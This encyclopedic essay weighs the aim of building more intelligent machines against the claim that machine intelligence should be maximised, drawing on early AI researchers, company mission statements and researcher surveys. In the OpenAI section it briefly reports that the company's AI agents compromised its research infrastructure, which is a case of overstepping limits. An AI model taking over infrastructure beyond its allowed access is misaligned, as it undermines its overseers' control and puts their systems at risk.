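# Greater machine intelligence as the goal of AI, and the case for maximising it

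## The two claims and the premises behind them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research and engineering that aims to make machines perceive, reason, learn and act. In his lecture slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked "Why are we doing AI?" and listed the usual answers: to create intelligent systems, to understand human intelligence better, and to magnify the benefits that flow from it. Under the first answer he added, "The more intelligent, the better."

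The goal claim is that AI research should aim to create more intelligent machines. The stronger maximisation claim is that more machine intelligence is always better, so people should increase it as far as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made the maximisation claim in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that "Intelligence makes everything better" and that society should put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity".

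A person can accept the goal claim and reject the maximisation claim. Pharmacologists, for example, look for stronger drugs because a weak antibiotic leaves the infection in place, but no doctor thinks the strongest possible drug is always best. An anaesthetic has to be strong enough to keep the patient unconscious during surgery, but a dose far beyond that can stop the patient's breathing. A drug's strength is worth having only as far as it helps the patient. Similarly, someone can want software that reads X-rays better than today's does and still think that extra intelligence would be useless or dangerous beyond some point.

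Suppose a single number, x, could express the level of machine intelligence, and let V(x) be the overall value of having machines at that level. The goal claim requires V to be higher at some reachable level above today's than it is now. The maximisation claim requires V to rise with every increase in x. If V rises for a while and then levels off or falls, the goal claim is true but the maximisation claim is false.

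Many people hold roughly this combination of views. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, opens with the remark that new AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. It then calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Because the prohibition is conditional, a signatory could still favour unlimited increase later, but could not consistently hold that more machine intelligence is better in all circumstances.

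### Intelligence and objectives

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 of them from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Alfred Binet thought its core was judgement, or good sense. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined it as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Legg and Hutter found that most of the definitions describe an agent (anything that perceives and acts) that deals with its surroundings, succeeds at some objective, and adapts when the objective or the surroundings change. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

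Unless stated otherwise, intelligence here means the ability to achieve objectives across many different situations. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of the competing proposals, places this definition among the closest to a consensus, and Legg and Hutter gave it a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A thermostat achieves its objective almost every time, but it has very little intelligence in this sense because it has only one objective and deals with only one kind of situation.

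An objective is whatever a system's designers build or train it to bring about, such as a high score in a game, a reward during training or the completion of a stated task. The definition of intelligence depends on the system having an objective. Legg and Hutter pointed out in an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, that the intelligence of an agent with no objective would have no observable consequences.

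The definition leaves open which objectives an agent has. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call this the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. On that view, an agent can become more intelligent without becoming a better judge of which ends are worth pursuing. They note that one could define intelligence more widely to include such judgement. A machine that was intelligent in this wider sense could question the goals its designers gave it.

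### The standard model

Most AI research has followed what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model. People specify a fixed objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A machine is more intelligent if its actions can achieve the objective more reliably.

The route finder in a car's navigation system is a simple example. Its designers supply a map, a cost for each stretch of road (say, the minutes it takes to drive) and a goal criterion, which is a test of whether the car has arrived. The program has to find the sequence of roads that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. Suppose that a driver wants to get from home to the station, and that two junctions, A and B, lie in between:

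| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Home to A | 4 |
| Home to B | 7 |
| A to B | 2 |
| A to station | 12 |
| B to station | 5 |

One common method is to keep extending whichever unfinished route is quickest so far. From home, A is 4 minutes away and B is 7, so the program extends the route to A first. Going through A takes 6 minutes to reach B, which is faster than the direct road, and 16 minutes to reach the station. The quickest unfinished route is now the one to B through A, and extending it reaches the station in 11 minutes. No other unfinished route could be faster, so the program stops and gives the driver the route through A and then B.

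The program never checks whether minutes are the right thing to count. If the driver would rather avoid tolls, someone has to add tolls to the quantity being minimised, and the same search may then produce a different route. A more intelligent route finder would cope with larger maps, or with accidents and road closures that its designers had not foreseen, but it would still minimise the quantity they had chosen.

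Other AI systems fit the same pattern. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards that follow its actions. The designers choose the reward function and a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program then learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and r₁ the reward at the second. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. Russell notes that other fields use the same approach, with control engineers minimising costs, statisticians minimising losses and economists maximising utility. Russell also argues that the model is a mistake for capable machines in the real world, because people can rarely specify their objectives completely and correctly.

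### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks, but more precise definitions conflict. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead takes a well-educated adult as the standard. It gives AI systems the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people and combines the results into a score, with 100% signifying AGI. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg prefers a scale, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. His "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the entire human range, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. *AI Must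 Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises many such definitions, arguing in part that human cognition is not really general and so is a poor standard for generality.

The lack of agreement makes it hard to judge claims that AGI has arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

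"More intelligent" can mean better at the same tasks or competent at more of them. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, which learned to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate.

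A superintelligence is a system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses almost exactly this definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher bar by comparing the machine with large organisations of people. The exact threshold matters little to someone who holds the maximisation claim, because they would not want to stop at either AGI or superintelligence.

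### Instrumental and intrinsic value

A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else, and intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. Money is the usual example of instrumental value, and happiness of intrinsic value. Some things, such as health, arguably have both. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, blames much confusion about AGI on a failure to distinguish kinds of value, and adds a third, survival value, which a thing has if it helps a species persist.

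Most arguments for building intelligent machines appeal to the instrumental value of intelligence. Klotz describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner acquire other abilities, which is why it looks useful for almost any purpose. It also makes possible some things that many people value for their own sake, such as scientific understanding and art, but valuing intelligence for that reason still treats it as a means. The claim that intelligence has intrinsic value means that it would be worth having even if nothing else came of it.

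### The argument for maximisation

People who hold the maximisation claim seldom lay out their reasoning step by step. Andreessen's manifesto, for instance, is largely a series of sentences that begin "We believe". Written out in full, the instrumental argument needs five premises:

1. Intelligence comes in degrees, so that people can compare machines by it and increase it.
2. Intelligence is the source of most human benefits.
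3. Further increases in intelligence will keep adding benefits.
4. The machine's intelligence will serve ends that people have reason to want.
5. No other aim would do as well.

Therefore, people should increase machine intelligence as far as possible.

Talk of "more" intelligence depends on Premise 1. Genewein and colleagues, for example, write of a "continuum of machine intelligence" that extends well past the human level. The premise would be false if intelligence did not come in amounts, a possibility the blogger Mike Brock takes seriously in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026).

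The second premise is about the past. Klotz presents the case for it before challenging the value of general intelligence. Humans have settled every continent, eradicated smallpox and more than doubled their average lifespan since pre-agricultural times, and the standard account credits general intelligence with all of this. Premise 2 would be false if most of the credit belonged to something that intelligence does not supply, such as favourable natural conditions.

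Premise 3 is about the future and can be read in two ways. If it means only that some further increases in intelligence would do good, it supports the goal claim but not the maximisation claim, which requires the benefits of every further increase to exceed its costs. Andreessen seems to intend the stronger reading, since the manifesto describes a chain running from intelligence through productivity and wages to new demand, "with no upper bound". The premise would be false if a bottleneck ended further gains. A bottleneck is a step that better thinking does not speed up, such as waiting to see whether a drug has side effects after ten years.

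Premise 4 is necessary because of how researchers define intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to achieve objectives of any kind, we cannot infer from a machine's high intelligence what it will pursue or what its owners will use it for. The premise uses the words "have reason to want" because people sometimes ask for things that would ruin them. It would be false if more intelligent machines became better at achieving ends that harm people. Someone might try to make the premise true by adopting the wider definition that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe, which includes good judgement about goals. But premises 1 to 3 would then have to be true of this wider ability as well, and a machine that only got better at achieving its objectives would no longer count as more intelligent.

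The last premise, premise 5, compares maximising machine intelligence with other uses of the same money, electricity and researchers' time. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) would prefer the field to pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals. If it must have one overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. Premise 5 would be false if pursuing such a goal directly did people at least as much good as maximising intelligence.

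Anyone who rejects one of the five premises need not accept the conclusion on the basis of this argument. The goal claim is easier to defend because it requires only that some increase in intelligence is possible, does more good than harm and is a sensible use of the effort. It does not require that intelligence is the source of most human benefits or that every further increase is worthwhile.

A separate argument for the maximisation claim is that intelligence has intrinsic value, which makes premises 2 to 4 unnecessary. If intelligence does have intrinsic value, more of it makes the world better in one respect, whether or not people benefit. Russell's slides include a passage about the futurists Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec, who suggested that humanity's preservation may seem less important once it has created more intelligent entities. The intrinsic-value argument still depends on premise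 1, because there must be such a thing as more intelligence. It also depends on some version of premise 5, since happiness or human lives may have intrinsic value too, and could outweigh that of intelligence. But evidence that smarter machines would not benefit people would defeat only the instrumental argument.

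## What AI researchers and companies have said they aim for

### The founders' aims

The field got its name from a funding application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It suggested that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, working out how to make machines intelligent. John McCarthy taught mathematics there. His co-proposers were Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard who had built a machine that imitated learning in nerve cells; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon, who had developed the mathematical theory of information at Bell Labs.

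The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer research project on artificial intelligence started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could, in principle, be described so exactly that a machine could simulate it. The researchers hoped to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. In a short entry on self-improvement, they guessed that a truly intelligent machine would probably work on improving itself. Other entries deal with nets of artificial neurons, the efficiency of calculations, and creativity, which they suspected was competent thinking with a little randomness added.

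The Dartmouth proposal says a good deal about whether such machines were possible but gives no reason to want them. It is relevant to at most the first of the five premises in the argument for maximisation, that people can increase machine intelligence. That may be normal for a short application to a foundation that already funded science. But McCarthy had decades to supply the missing reasons, and his later statements of the field's aim are not much fuller.

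McCarthy (1978), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for Collier's Encyclopedia, wrote that the ultimate goal was to understand intelligence well enough "to make computers more intelligent than people". His notes for the article include a heading on "the problem for humanity" with nothing under it. McCarthy (1989), in *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, opened with much the same goal, "machines more capable than humans" at problems that require intelligence, and added that it was probably far off.

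By 2007, the target was slightly lower. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that the ultimate effort was to write programs that could solve problems and achieve goals "as well as humans", though many people in particular research areas were much less ambitious. He thought that an AI system might one day raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI. He also mentioned, without answering the objection, that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had called the whole idea obscene, anti-human and immoral.

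"More intelligent than people" is a threshold, and someone can want machines to cross it without wanting their intelligence to keep increasing forever. So none of this amounts to a claim that machine intelligence should be maximised.

### Nilsson, Boden and Simon

Other researchers have set a lower aim or a different one. Rapaport collected several of their statements in *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Nils Nilsson wrote in a 1971 textbook that the goal was to build machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Engineers can pursue that goal one task at a time, and they would reach it when no such tasks remained. The philosopher Margaret Boden wrote in 1977 that AI meant using programs to learn how intelligence works, especially how people think. Someone with Boden's aim might learn more from a program that played mediocre chess in a human way than from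 one that beat everybody by checking millions of positions.

Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, described the two aims in a 1983 chapter called *Why Should Machines Learn?* The first was to get computers to do smart things so that people would not have to do them. The second was to simulate human beings to find out how they work, and perhaps help them to work a little better. The first aim is unusual among these early statements because it includes a reason, which is to save people trouble.

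Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, credited a half-joking definition to B. Raphael in 1971, which says that AI is a collective name for the problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. Rapaport points out that a problem therefore stops being AI once someone solves it. A field defined this way could never finish its work, but only because its name would always refer to whatever was still unsolved.

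### The Lighthill report

In Britain, which aim AI was pursuing became a funding question. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic science, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field and published his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, in 1973.

Lighthill sorted the research by its purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed at useful machines for industry, science and the military. Category C used computers to study the central nervous system, with the aim of understanding brains and behaviour. Category B, which stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", lay between them. Its researchers built general-purpose machines that could, for instance, see and handle objects. Lighthill thought this work was justified mainly by what it contributed to A and C, and judged that it had contributed little.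 He expected the work in A and C to continue, but increasingly as part of the sciences and industries it served.

His main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion: the number of possibilities that a program has to search grows so quickly with the size of the problem that methods which work on toy examples fail on real ones. An early chess program that McCarthy described shows the effect. It considered seven plausible moves, seven replies to each, and so on to a depth of four, which makes 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 final positions. Looking just two moves deeper would have meant 117,649. (McCarthy's own point was that most of the 2,401 were unnecessary, since a program can drop a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it.)

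The Council cut its support, and for the rest of the decade serious AI research in Britain continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, the government's response to Japan's plans for a new generation of computers.

McCarthy reviewed Lighthill's report in 1974 and rejected the way it divided the field. In a passage that Rapaport reproduces, he wrote that the main scientific activity of AI researchers was, or should be, studying the structure of information and of problem solving, "independently of applications and independently of its realization in animals or humans". Lighthill's scheme had no category for such work, because it put applications under A and animals and humans under C, and treated everything else as a bridge between them. The two men also disagreed about results, but their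 deeper disagreement was over whether intelligence is worth studying for its own sake, which no robot demonstration could have settled.

### OpenAI's changing mission

Professors no longer set the field's direction by themselves. Francesca Rossi, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in her introduction to the AAAI (2025) report on the future of AI research that more and more researchers work in companies, where the necessary hardware is easier to get. Those companies' mission statements are now the most widely read accounts of what AI is for.

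OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the easiest to follow over time because it began as a nonprofit. American nonprofits have to describe their mission in a yearly tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the wording in the returns for 2016 to 2024:

| Return for | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
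|---|---|
| 2016 | It would advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no need to make a financial return. It would help the world build safe AI and would share its plans openly. |
| 2018 | It dropped the sentence about sharing plans and belonging to a larger community. |
| 2020 | It dropped "as a whole". |
| 2021 | Its mission was now to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity. It would develop and deploy safe AI itself. |
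| 2022 | It added the word "safely" before "benefits humanity". |
| 2024 | It cut the statement to one sentence: its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". |

In 2016, OpenAI's stated goal was to advance intelligence in a way that would benefit humanity. From 2021, its goal was to build a particular kind of system. In 2024, OpenAI assumed that AGI would exist and made a promise only about its effects. OpenAI did not say in any of these returns how intelligent its machines should become, or that more intelligence is always better.

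The loss of the safety wording attracted the most criticism. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the word "safely" had appeared in every previous return. By Willison's record, the word first appeared in 2022, although every earlier version promised safe AI technology in some form. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, concluded that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. OpenAI replies that the words changed "to serve the same goal", and it still discusses safety at length elsewhere. One deleted word is not enough to establish a company's priorities. Ebrahim also makes a narrower point that is harder to answer, which is that outsiders will find it difficult to hold the directors to safety when the official mission doesn't mention it.

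In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He wanted to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and he feared that a few companies might otherwise control superintelligence. He wrote that OpenAI might one day have to give up some empowerment for resilience, and he expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

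Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found that OpenAI's 2026 principles put less emphasis on AGI than its 2018 charter did, and more on spreading its technology widely. The more important difference may be that the 2026 principles omit the charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. That promise was easier for outsiders to check than a commitment to "universal prosperity", which OpenAI could claim almost any product serves. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* noted that the fifth principle, adaptability, explicitly reserves the right to change course.

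### An automated researcher and "abundant intelligence"

OpenAI has more specific plans for the next few years. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, named three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy while sharing the gains, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. The first goal partly replaces AGI as the target. Altman called AGI a "hugely overloaded" term and said he would rather have a true automated researcher by March 2028 than a definition that satisfies everyone (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*).

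An AI system that does AI research is the self-improving machine that the Dartmouth group proposed, now with a target date. It is also the part of the plan closest to maximisation, since each generation of systems would help to produce a more capable one. But Altman and Pachocki defended it mainly as a means of making AI systems follow human intentions, which they argued is a hard research problem that people will need AI's help to solve in time. They also wrote that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and called for an international body that could slow down the most advanced work when necessary.

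Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) went further. Although the company was by then making strong progress towards the automated researcher, it denied that rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving their successors, is "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It said the decision should depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choice, a position inconsistent with the maximisation claim.

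OpenAI had recently acted partly on this view. In July 2026 it discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra, which showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers shifted to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

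In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, described a commercial cycle in which better intelligence brings wider adoption, adoption supports more investment, and investment pays for better intelligence. This looks a lot like the feedback loop that Andreessen wants to drive to infinity, except that Friar would add computing capacity only "against credible demand" and stated the goal as "more useful intelligence within reach".

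Friar argued that customers should ask how much intelligence a job requires, and should count the cost of a successful result, including retries and mistakes. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, while a strong model costs $5 and succeeds nine times in ten. If the customer can spot failures at no cost and try again, a success costs $10 on average with the cheap model (1 ÷ 0.1) and about $5.56 with the strong one (5 ÷ 0.9). On an easier job, where both models always succeed, choosing the strong one wastes $4. So for any given job, beyond some point the customer has no reason to buy more intelligence. Friar expects total demand to keep growing because cheaper and better models make new jobs worth doing, though this forecast could be wrong.

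### What the other companies say

Google DeepMind's founders used to describe their mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The current version, given on the company's *Finding humour in AI* page, is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", which states the benefits alongside the work on AI rather than as a later step. Google DeepMind's About page says it also wants to advance science, transform work and help solve humanity's biggest challenges, and cites AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of its work so far.

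Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes some public good. According to Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company wants its systems to be reliable, interpretable and steerable, none of which is a measure of intelligence. But it also wants to build "frontier" systems, the most capable of their time, and to start a race to the top in which developers compete on safety. To lead that race, it has to keep making more capable models. A sceptic could fairly say that in practice this commits Anthropic to increasing its models' capabilities in much the same way as its rivals, though for a different reason.

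Meta talks about superintelligence more freely than the others. Fortune (2025) obtained the June 2025 memo in which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new division and a vision of "personal superintelligence for everyone". He explained his reasoning in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), writing that the main purpose of superintelligence should be invention, because a person can ask only so many questions in a day but there is no limit to the number of valuable things a superintelligence could invent for them. This is a case for the third premise of the maximisation argument, that further intelligence will keep adding benefits. Zuckerberg also gave a reason to doubt that premise in the same letter, where he expects human jobs to survive partly because there will always be "a finite amount of compute". If computing power is scarce, people have to choose which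 inventions to pursue, however many are possible.

Zuckerberg responds to the fourth premise, about whose ends the machine will serve, by proposing to give everyone superintelligence. He thinks that people's values conflict too much for any single system to be good for all of them, and that people with equally powerful tools would keep one another in check. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. The example depends on the court having a judge and rules of procedure. It is less clear what would take their place in a conflict outside court between two people with superintelligent help.

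Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and now SpaceXAI, has two stated versions of its aim. SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* page gives a modest one, which is to build AI tools that help researchers solve complex problems and develop new technologies. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Musk described the joint mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (Fortune, 2026). Taken literally, that is closer to the maximisation claim than anything in the other companies' statements. It makes scale part of the mission and gives understanding as the purpose, without mentioning benefit to people. It is unclear how literally Musk meant it, since he made a joke about the word "space" in the same post.

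Musk's remark aside, these companies all say they want more capable machines for people's benefit, as Microsoft does with its "humanist superintelligence". They disagree mostly about who should control the machines and how carefully to proceed.

### What researchers say when asked

Company executives write mission statements, and their researchers may see things differently. The best recent evidence of researchers' views comes from the survey behind the AAAI report. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote about 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025, drawing on answers from 475 of their colleagues. About 20% of respondents were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% gave a company, and 53% were in North America.

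According to van der Weij's summary in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% prioritised pursuing AGI directly. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 77% is not a share of all 475. Just over 55%, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and another chapter of the report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, gives a figure of 36%, or about 170, for its own topic. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, the 77% represents roughly 130 to 200 researchers, most of them probably academics.

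The two options also overlap. A researcher who wanted AGI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, as OpenAI says it does, would have had to choose which of the two to put first. And 70% opposed halting AGI research until there were ways to make it fully safe and controllable. Still, the answers show that most of these researchers would not make AGI their first priority regardless of risk. The answers fit the goal claim much better than the maximisation claim.

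In the same survey, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up the existing approaches would produce AGI. They answered in late 2024 or early 2025, and AI has advanced a lot since. By September 2026 OpenAI had what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 working days of work for every day of human work. Still, over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

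Scale does not account for all of this progress. OpenAI raised one model's score on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, from 13.3% to 38.3% by improving the software around the model without changing the model itself. So the respondents may still be right that scaling alone would not be enough to reach AGI, though without an agreed definition of AGI it is hard to say what would prove them wrong. But AI was not close to its limits in early 2025, as some readers may have taken their answer to mean.

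For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19, and noted every value that researchers used to justify their work. The most common were performance, generalisation (doing well on new data), quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm.

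These figures are dated, because all of the papers came out before 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. They are also weak evidence of why the authors chose their careers, because people do not usually explain that in a technical paper. They are stronger evidence of what an author in those years had to show to be published and cited, which was a better result on a measurable task.

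### Aims, motives and rewards

A field's official aim, its researchers' motives and the work its funders reward can all differ. McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" to bring them closer together. He and Shannon had just edited a book on automata, or abstract computing machines, and had received too many papers that had little to do with making machines intelligent. McCarthy wrote that the new name "nailed the flag to the mast" and made people compare their current projects with the long-term goal.

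McCarthy's motive seems to have come before any argument. He traced his interest to a 1948 symposium on the brain, where he remembered hearing about intelligent computers. When he reread the proceedings decades later, he found that nobody there had said anything about making them. Lighthill repeated the suggestion, presumably not in full seriousness, that the men who built robots were making up for being unable to bear children. Motives like these help explain how so many people could work towards the goal without writing down a reason, but they have no bearing on whether it is a good one.

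Funders have steered AI research in directions that its stated aim would not predict. In 1958, McCarthy and Minsky asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a room, two programmers and a keypunch machine. They got all of it, plus six graduate students, without writing a proposal, because the laboratory had an open-ended military contract with money to spare. At about the same time, IBM closed down its own promising AI work, partly, as far as McCarthy could tell, because it wanted the public to think of computers as mere data processors. McCarthy also complained that once chess programs began to attract prizes and buyers, people worked on winning games and neglected what they could learn from chess about thinking. He compared this to geneticists organising fruit fly races and concentrating on breeding faster flies.

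Today much of the money comes from customers and investors. In August 2025, according to Fortune (2025), nearly all of Meta's revenue, which had reached $46.6 billion in the latest quarter, came from advertising on its apps, and despite the talk of superintelligence its mission was still to improve the products that keep people using those apps. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* made a similar point about the 2026 letter, in which "balance of power" appears 23 times. Zuckerberg may well mean what he wrote about empowering individuals, but he did not say what Meta would do if a personal agent saved its owner time by keeping them off Instagram, which would cost the company money.

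OpenAI's directors say that it faces no such conflict. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the business and hold shares in it worth about $130 billion. The more the company earns, the more money the Foundation will have for curing diseases and making society resilient to AI. This argument is sound but incomplete. Gioino puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, so roughly three quarters of any rise in the company's value goes to Microsoft, employees and other investors, who profit from AI that sells whether or not it benefits humanity. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* pointed out that Altman and Pachocki published their plan to benefit everyone on the same day that OpenAI filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public.

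## Building intelligent machines in order to understand human intelligence

Herbert Simon's second aim for AI, to simulate people and so find out how they work, assumes that a computer program can be a scientific theory. If a psychologist says that someone solved a problem by "insight", it is hard to say what would prove the claim wrong. A programmer has to spell out every step or the program will not run. Anyone can then give the program a new problem and compare its behaviour with people's. On this view, if the two match closely enough, the program explains the human ability, because it shows how a series of simple steps could produce it.

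### Newell and Simon's method

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) made this argument with the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. The program itself was their theory of human problem solving, in the way that a differential equation can be a theory of an electrical circuit. The computer was a convenient way to find out what the theory predicted, and they were not comparing computers with brains, or relays with synapses.

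Newell and colleagues gave the program 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic of modern logic, in the order of the book, and let it use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. After they cleared those theorems from its memory, it failed to prove a later one that it had previously proved in about ten seconds. Given one earlier theorem as a hint, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. People also do better when they start with easier exercises or get a hint, so Newell and colleagues took these results as evidence that the program resembled a human problem solver.

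Newell, Shaw and Simon knew the standard warning that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". They answered that nobody had a better theory. The only other fully specified method was to search through every possibility, and their main version of it would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. This answer was reasonable in 1958, but it weakens once someone builds a second program that succeeds in a different way.

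Newell and Simon had not fitted the Logic Theorist to data about people, but they tried to fit later programs to such data. They asked people to talk while solving a problem, transcribed what they said, and inferred from the transcript what each person knew and did at every stage. Psychologists call this protocol analysis, and Waterman and Newell tried to automate it with a program called PAS-I. Newell and Simon compared the transcript with a record of their own program's steps and changed the program where the two differed. They also tried to leave out anything people cannot do, such as very rapid arithmetic. If a student spends five minutes on a dead end before finding a proof, a program that goes straight to the answer is better at logic than the student but does not correctly explain how the student solved the problem.

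### Marr's three levels

How closely does a program have to match a person? David Marr, who studied vision, offered a way to answer this in his 1982 book *Vision*. He distinguished three levels at which one can explain any system that processes information: what it computes and why, by what procedure, and in what hardware. A child and a pocket calculator can both add 27 and 35:

| Level | Child | Calculator |
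|---|---|---|
| What is computed | The sum, 62 | The sum, 62 |
| Procedure | Add the units, carry 1, add the tens | Add two strings of binary digits |
| Hardware | Brain, perhaps with pencil and paper | Transistors |

The child and the machine are alike only at the first level. Correct answers alone would never reveal the difference, but mistakes and timing can. A child who forgets to carry when adding 27 and 35 will answer 52, a mistake that a machine working in binary is unlikely to make. A child who counts upwards from 27 will take much longer to add 35 than to add 5. This is why psychologists record errors and reaction times as well as correct answers.

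Cognitive scientists have often felt free to ignore the hardware that a mind runs on. *Integrating levels of explanation*, a 2026 article on the future of the field, argues that this hardware is becoming more relevant because people now ask whether something without neurons could have a mind.

### Aircraft, birds and chess programs

An aeroplane flies by different mechanisms from a bird. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use this familiar comparison to argue that a machine can match a natural ability without explaining it. They call assuming otherwise the ascription fallacy. But we can still learn something about birds from aircraft, because the same aerodynamics applies to both. Marr thought that nobody could understand bird flight by studying feathers alone, without a theory of how wings produce lift. Building aircraft can help with that theory,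 though it will not reveal how a pigeon's muscles work.

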